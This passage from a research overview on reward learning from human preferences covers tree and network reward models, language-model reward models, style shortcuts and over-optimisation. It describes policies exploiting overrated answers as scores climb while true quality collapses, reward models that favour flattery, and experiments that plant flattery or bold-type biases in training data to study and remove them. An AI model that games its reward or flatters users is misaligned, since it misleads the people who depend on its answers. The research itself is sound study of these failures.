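The networks did best on every task, but the newer trees did nearly as well on two of them. The gap was largest on Follow, where the true reward is a simple linear function that a tree can only approximate in steps. On that task, changing how the tree chose its thresholds made a bigger difference than replacing the tree with a network. Neither kind of model got much worse with a quarter of the preferences or a quarter of the trajectories, and both tolerated wrong answers in up to about 20% of comparisons.

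On Follow and Land, the trees agreed with the collected preferences more often than the networks did, but they led to worse policies. The reward model that predicts comparisons more accurately is therefore not always the better one for training a policy.

Reading a tree's rules can reveal what it failed to learn. The best tree for Chase had 17 regions and correctly gave low rewards below an altitude of 50. But the true reward was highest at a distance of 20 from the other aircraft, and the smallest distance in any of the tree's rules was 43.3.

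Human comparisons are noisier than those generated by a program. In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) trained a network on 100 human preferences between random 20-step trajectories in a maze with continuous coordinates. The network predicted 79.8% of test preferences correctly, but it had overfitted and gave high rewards for moving down near the starting point. The policy trained on those rewards only moved down.

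The researchers then got more training labels from the same 100 human answers, without changing the network. They grouped trajectories that stayed close together at every step, ranked the groups by the human answers, and used that ranking to label 4,115 pairs. Accuracy rose to 84.7%, and the policy moved through the maze. The extra labels rely on the assumption that similar trajectories deserve similar ranks, and add no new human judgments. With 200 human answers, accuracy was about 89% with or without the extra labels, but the policy was still better with them. The evidence is limited because the researchers trained only three policies per reward model. When they repeatedly collected new trajectories from the policy, the grouping made the results worse.

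### Learning from a few dozen comparisons

The LessWrong commenter who suggested a table to Kirchner thought that architecture mattered less than the effort of gathering preferences. Recent work has reduced that effort considerably, at least in simulation. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) allowed 60 comparisons for each of 12 control tasks, including simulated walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, while the reward networks had more than 4,000 weights between their two hidden layers alone.

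Their method first trains the network briefly on a small starting set of comparisons and records how its weights change. It then confines further learning to 200 directions in weight space and estimates the uncertainty along them. It uses this estimate to choose the comparison whose answer should be most informative about the rewards. The method predicted held-out preferences at least as well as four other ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, and it ran about five times as fast as training five separate networks.

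Averaged over the 12 tasks, all five methods led to similar policies, which did as well as policies trained on the true reward or slightly worse. Better predictions of preferences therefore made little difference to behaviour, which partly supports the commenter's view. But all five methods used the same kind of network, and a simulated judge supplied the answers. With labels from crowds of real people, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to disagreement between annotators. The policies also learned from fixed collections of recorded behaviour. This usually keeps a policy close to the recordings, so errors in the reward may do less damage than if the policy could explore.

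Other methods need fewer comparisons because they draw on other sources of information. The overview in *UBP2* (2026) includes methods that use reward models pretrained on similar tasks, models of how the environment responds to actions, and human demonstrations. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that learning a representation of behaviour before using any preferences greatly reduces the number of labels needed. In these cases, the work of gathering preferences depends on the model's design, so the two can't be ranked as separate concerns.

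The same dependence appears in theory. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, note that earlier guarantees for preference-based reinforcement learning covered only tables, and that the bounds grew with the number of state–action pairs. A 100 × 100 grid with four actions has 40,000 such pairs. Their bound depends instead on the complexity of the functions allowed for the preferences and for the environment's responses. For preferences linear in d known features, the complexity of the preference functions is roughly proportional to d, however many states there are. The guarantee holds only if the true preferences belong to the allowed set of functions.

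### When the policy trains alongside the reward model

The commenter also expected the most likely failures to come from training the policy in parallel with the reward model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this worry in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They trained a policy and a reward model together in the usual loop, using simulated preferences, then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. If the reward model has captured the task, the new policy should do about as well as the original.

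In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the researchers kept the number of comparisons at 2,000 but varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of questions. More training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse. With the longest training, most of the compared clips showed good running, so the researchers suspect that the reward model learned little about the clumsy early movements a new policy has to get past. Longer training had no such effect in a small gridworld.

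Another experiment used a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms, with rewards for staying in the inner one. The reward model was a network whose input was a one-hot code for the current cell. The original policies mostly stayed in the inner room, so the 2,500 comparisons covered much of the outer room poorly. For the poorly covered cells, the network sometimes produced rewards higher than any in the inner room. Some of the new policies did better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

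Averaging five networks removed these failures. The networks' errors fall in different cells, so averaging lowers the false peaks. If the errors were independent and equally large, averaging five networks would reduce their typical size by 55%. With averaging, every new policy did at least as well as the original policy trained alongside the same reward model. The original policies hardly changed, so the benefit of using five networks instead of one would not have been visible from them alone.

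McKinney and colleagues didn't try a table of rewards on this grid, although its 400 cells would have made that easy. A table with a prior centred on zero could not have produced false peaks in the unvisited cells, because it would have left them at zero, below the best of the visited cells. The network took a one-hot code as its input, so it had no advantage over a table that could offset this risk. The commenter was right that training a policy alongside a reward model can cause failures, but how severe they were in this gridworld depended on the architecture.

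## Reward models for language, where no table can be filled

A chatbot's answer is rarely identical to one that somebody has already judged. Llama 3.1, a family of language models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10⁵¹¹ possible 100-token answers. The best answer also depends on the prompt, so a table would need a separate row for every pair of prompt and answer.

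Filling only the rows that have data wouldn't help predict judgments of new answers. In a typical dataset, each prompt comes with two answers and one judgment, so 10,000 judgments form a comparison graph of 20,000 answers in 10,000 separate pairs. A table with a normal prior gives every winner the same positive score, every loser the same negative score and every new answer zero. It reproduces all the judgments but predicts even odds for any two new answers.

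The table of states in the previous section could score new trajectories by adding up the scores of their parts. A table of words could score new answers the same way, but it would give "the drug is safe, not dangerous" and "the drug is dangerous, not safe" the same score.

### From text to a score

Developers start with a pretrained language model, which computes a hidden representation for each token it reads. Its final layer turns this into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a single list of weights, w. If x is the prompt, y is the answer and h(x, y) is the hidden representation at the answer's last token, the score is

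r(x, y) = w · h(x, y).

The last token matters because these models read from left to right, so only its representation can depend on the whole text.

Training then minimises the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. It can change only w, or all of the language model's weights as well. Low-rank adaptation trains fewer parameters by keeping each large weight matrix fixed and learning a small correction to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

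Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so scores for different prompts have no common zero point. The same was true of the drinks and soups, which nobody compared with each other. If a poem scores 3 and a proof written for another prompt scores 2, the poem isn't necessarily better work.

### What pretraining contributes

To test how much a reward model depends on its language model, Pukdee and colleagues left the 8 billion parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct unchanged and used comparisons to learn only the 4,096 numbers in w. After training on 10,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers to general requests, the model ordered 82.2% of test pairs correctly, where chance is 50%. The hidden representations must therefore have already contained most of the necessary information. Not all of that information came from predicting text, because Meta had also trained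 this version of Llama on human preferences.

Training the whole language model can add information that the original representations lack, but it can also damage those representations. In 2024, Rui Yang and colleagues kept the original final layer and continued training it to generate text while training a second output to predict scores. The resulting reward models were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of data than models trained only on comparisons. This suggests that ordinary training on comparisons discards some of what makes pretrained representations useful.

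Older experiments measured how accuracy depends on the language model's size and the number of comparisons. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters to judge summaries, using 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out data by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. But pretraining can't replace comparisons entirely. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that their reward models, whatever their size, did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

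Pretraining also influences which answers a reward model favours. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that the same developer trained on the same comparisons, one starting from Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. For a prompt to name the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest.

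To test whether this was a general pattern, Christian and colleagues scored lists of words with ten leading reward models. They used 54 variations of the prompt, half of them negative, asking for the worst thing ever. On the positive prompts, the Llama models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma gave these words before any preference training. The researchers then trained their own reward models from both families, with identical settings and varying amounts of data. They report that the difference was repeatable and "surprisingly durable".

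Datasets of ordinary requests presumably contain few comparisons that show whether love is greater than freedom. As with the untasted drinks, many scoring functions fit the comparisons equally well. The language model's earlier training helps determine which one the reward model learns.

Even a pretrained model may miss useful information in the text. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. With text alone, none reached 0.74 on a measure of ranking quality where chance is 0.5. Adding four features (the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it was a refusal) raised the best result to 0.84. A program can calculate all four from the text, so the gain came from making them explicit. The gain might not carry over to another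 dataset, where people may feel differently about long answers or refusals.

### Changing the training data

Pukdee and colleagues also trained linear scores on three other datasets, again with 10,000 comparisons each, and tested all four scores on UltraFeedback. PKU-SafeRLHF mainly concerns safety, and SHP comes from votes on Reddit. The next table gives the average gap between learned scores (the margin) and the connectivity between the training comparisons and the test set.

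| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Training on a different dataset lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points, but every score stayed far above the 50% that a table would achieve. Pukdee and colleagues explain the differences with their theorem about margin and connectivity. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, which are less informative about the general requests in UltraFeedback. SHP has the highest connectivity but the smallest margins. The explanation is plausible, but four datasets are too few to establish it. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity but slightly higher accuracy.

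The researchers relabeled the UltraFeedback test pairs with another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The accuracies therefore measure agreement with that model, and people might have judged some pairs differently. The Skywork model and the linear scores both rely on Llama 3.1, so they may also share biases from pretraining. Part of the drop between datasets may come from different standards of judgment, since a score that correctly predicts Reddit users' votes would lose accuracy wherever those votes differ from the Skywork model's labels.

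### The same answers with different requests

A reward model can do well on many tests just by recognising good writing, without considering what the user asked for. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark on which this doesn't work. Zhou and Li had language models write four answers to each of 1,097 requests, in styles such as terse and formal or casual and detailed, and then write a new prompt for each answer that made it the best of the four. For a request to define armed robbery, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers. Two paraphrases of each prompt brought the total to 13,164 prompts.

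Suppose a reward model ignores the prompt and always ranks the four answers in the same order. In any pair of answers, each is better than the other for equally many prompts, so the model gets exactly half of the comparisons right. It also picks the best of the four exactly a quarter of the time. A table with one quality score per answer would get the same results, even if people had compared every answer thousands of times.

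Among the 24 models and scoring methods that Zhou and Li tested, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B ordered the most pairs correctly (70.0%). It picked the best of the four answers 49.2% of the time. If its errors on the three comparisons for each prompt were independent, it would pick the best answer only 34% of the time, so its errors must cluster on particular prompts. Some methods scored below chance. One of them, which asked a 7-billion-parameter language model to grade each answer separately, ordered 43.8% of pairs correctly, probably because two answers often got the same grade and the benchmark counts a tie as an error.

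Accuracy also depended on the reward model's design. A standard reward model built from the Tulu 3 language model got 62.7% of pairs right, against 55.4% for an implicit reward model from the same family. This agrees with Razin and colleagues' finding that implicit models are less robust to changes in wording.

Zhou and Li also checked whether a model ranked the four answers identically for all three wordings of a prompt. The Skywork model did so 58% of the time. Consistency does not guarantee quality, because a model that ignored the prompt would always be consistent. The researchers inspected a random 20% of the instances by hand, but all the prompts and answers are synthetic, and real users may express their preferences less clearly.

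### Pairs on which reward models disagree

A different test looks for the cases where reward models disagree most. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected five answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a pool of 20 language models. They scored the answers with ten reward models and rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For each of the 45 pairings of reward models, they chose the ten pairs of answers for which the gap between the two answers' scores differed most from one model to the other. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then judged which answer in each of these 450 pairs was better.

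Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B agreed with the judge 91.6% of the time, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed 24.9% of the time. When two reward models prefer opposite answers, the judge can agree with only one of them, so the average rate has to be near 50% however good the models are. The average across the ten models was 49.9%. The 24.9% rate means that the judge usually rejected the Llama model's preference where it disagreed most sharply with the other nine. The model could still be right about most ordinary pairs.

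Even so, the model in last place supplied the test labels for the four-dataset study. The best model on RMGAP's pairs came seventh, with 37.6%. The three tests measure different things, and a high rank on one is weak evidence of a high rank on another.

The rescaling may affect the ranking. It uses each model's highest and lowest scores, so a few extreme scores squeeze that model's other scores together. The selection then tends to pick pairs with a large gap between the other model's scores. The choice of judge seems less of a problem, since Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a subset of 200 pairs.

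Luo, Cao and colleagues also used this way of choosing pairs to improve a reward model. After further training on 4,500 of the disputed pairs, its overall score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, although the score fell in two of the six categories. They didn't report a version trained on 4,500 randomly chosen pairs, so part of the gain may come simply from the extra data.

### When length or style predicts the winner

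People often prefer a longer or better organised answer because it contains more useful information. A network can fit many of these choices by rewarding length or layout, but this works only when length and layout go together with useful content.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) looked for shortcuts in 2,500 examples from the training data of several Skywork reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model whose only input was whether each answer used a list would therefore give lists a bonus of 0.64. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.18.

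To separate style from content, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that they changed mainly in one respect: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature and compared the majority with the preferences of four reward models and three language models acting as judges. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The reward models disagreed more than half the time about jargon and vagueness, but only about 15% of the time about lists, because people liked lists too. The language model judges preferred the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

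These tests count which answer scores higher and ignore the size of the gap. If two answers are identical apart from a list, a model that gives lists a bonus of just 0.01 will score the list higher every time, even though the odds it predicts could be realistic. That would be a minor fault in a model used only to predict probabilities, but it gives a policy trained to maximise the score an incentive to put everything in a list.

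### Removing a known bias

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, propose a method called DIR that trains a second, much smaller network alongside the reward model. This network receives the difference between the two answers' hidden representations and guesses whether the preferred answer is the longer one. The reward model's loss then includes a penalty for making that guess easy:

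total loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ · penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The penalty is the average log probability that the small network gives to the correct label, minus the average it would give to labels taken at random from other comparisons in the batch. Suppose half of the preferred answers are longer and the small network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time. The penalty is then log 0.9 − ½(log 0.9 + log 0.1), or about 1.10. If it can only guess, the penalty is zero. The two networks take turns, with the small one learning to detect length and the reward model learning to hide it.

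Hiding length completely would be a mistake if longer answers are somewhat better, because it would also remove some information about quality. DIR only partly reduced the correlation between length and score, from 0.533 for an ordinary reward model to 0.468 on the RM-Bench benchmark. These figures are hard to interpret. If they pool answers to different prompts, some of the correlation may come from differences in the overall level of scores between prompts, which the comparisons don't determine.

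Li and colleagues then used the reward models to train policies based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaged over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the DIR policy scored 66.2, compared with 62.8 for the baseline and 63.9 for the best competing method. But about three-quarters of the gain over the baseline came from a single trivia test, where the score rose from 32.6 to 55.9. The score on a reading test fell from 66.5 to 62.0. A policy based on a different language model improved by a similar amount overall, with gains spread more evenly across the tests. The DIR policy's answers were shorter, averaging 679 tokens compared with 754 for the baseline.

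The researchers created a flattery bias by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of some training answers. In one setting, 80% of the examples contained the phrase, and it belonged to the preferred answer 70% of the time. An ordinary reward model got 86.4% of normal test pairs right, but only 79.7% when the rejected answer began with the phrase. When the phrase belonged to the preferred answer only 30% of the time in training, the pattern reversed, and the model got 82.3% of normal pairs and 90.7% of pairs with the phrase right. In both cases, the network had learned how the phrase correlated with preference in the training data. In the first setting, DIR raised accuracy on the pairs with the phrase from 79.7% to 86.2%.

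A small amount of biased data can bias a reward model. Li and colleagues added pairs in which an answer in bold type beat the same answer in plain type. These pairs made up 0.7% of the training data, but an ordinary reward model trained on it preferred bold answers 89% of the time. DIR reduced this to 51%.

The method's main limit is that someone has to name each bias in advance and label it in the training data. Removing several biases at once also weakens the effect on each. When 40% of the examples contained the phrase, a model trained to ignore only flattery got 88.6% of the adversarial pairs right. A model trained to ignore both flattery and length got 84.4%, not much better than the 82.6% of an ordinary reward model.

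Bharadwaj and colleagues' simpler remedy has the same limit. They added training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature loses, and the model's disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### When a policy maximises the score

Policy training changes which answers the reward model has to judge. The usual goal is to maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original language model. This penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of answers differ from the old ones. As Christian and colleagues explain, the best policy under this goal gives answer y the probability

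P_new(y) = P_old(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer's probability grows exponentially with its score, so a rare answer can become common if the reward model overrates it enough.

Suppose about 90% of a language model's answers are ordinary, with a true utility of 0, and about 10% are good, with a true utility of 1. The reward model scores both kinds correctly. One answer in a million is flawed and has a true utility of −5, but the reward model scores it 10.

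| β | Share of flawed answers | Average learned score | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.0001% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 | 71% | 7.18 | −3.44 |

The learned score keeps rising, while the true utility rises at first and then collapses, which researchers call over-optimisation. An ordinary accuracy test would probably have given no warning, since 10,000 pairs of the original model's answers have only a 2% chance of including a flawed one.

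A safer way to use the same scores is to generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. With 100 answers, this almost always finds a good one and picks a flawed one only once in 10,000 attempts. It uses only the order of the scores, so it makes no difference whether the flawed answer scores 10 or 1,000.

Stiennon and colleagues saw this rise and fall in people's judgments in 2020. As they trained policies harder against their reward model for summaries, people at first liked the summaries better. With further training the summaries got worse, although the reward model predicted that they would keep improving.

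Human judgments were too expensive for a detailed study, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled the comparisons, and smaller reward models learned from its labels. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the change in the gold score closely followed

d(a − b·d) when picking the best of several answers, and

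d(a − b·log d) with reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and the second at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models and more comparisons generally led to higher gold scores. A stronger KL penalty didn't improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the original policy, so it had much the same effect as stopping the training earlier. The gold model was itself a network, however, so the curves describe how one reward model departs from another.

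Researchers later looked for ways to delay the decline. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and used the lowest of their scores, or lowered the average where the models disagreed. Both methods reduced over-optimisation. The same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that such groups worked better when the models were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their training on comparisons. Even then, policies learned to give answers that every model overrated, and averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. These findings fit Christian and colleagues' later evidence that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining.

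Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem either. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in policies trained by Direct Preference Optimization, sometimes within the first pass through the training comparisons.

Researchers have more recently studied which tests can predict how a reward model will behave during policy training. Accuracy alone isn't enough to predict this. Pukdee and colleagues point to findings from 2025 that a policy learns better from scores with high variance. If all of a policy's answers to a prompt get nearly the same score, it has little to learn from, even when the scores are in the right order. Sunghwan Kim and colleagues reported in the same year that results on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of the resulting policies. They recommend testing each reward model on many comparisons per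 prompt, using answers from various language models, and keeping the good and bad answers as similar as possible except in correctness.
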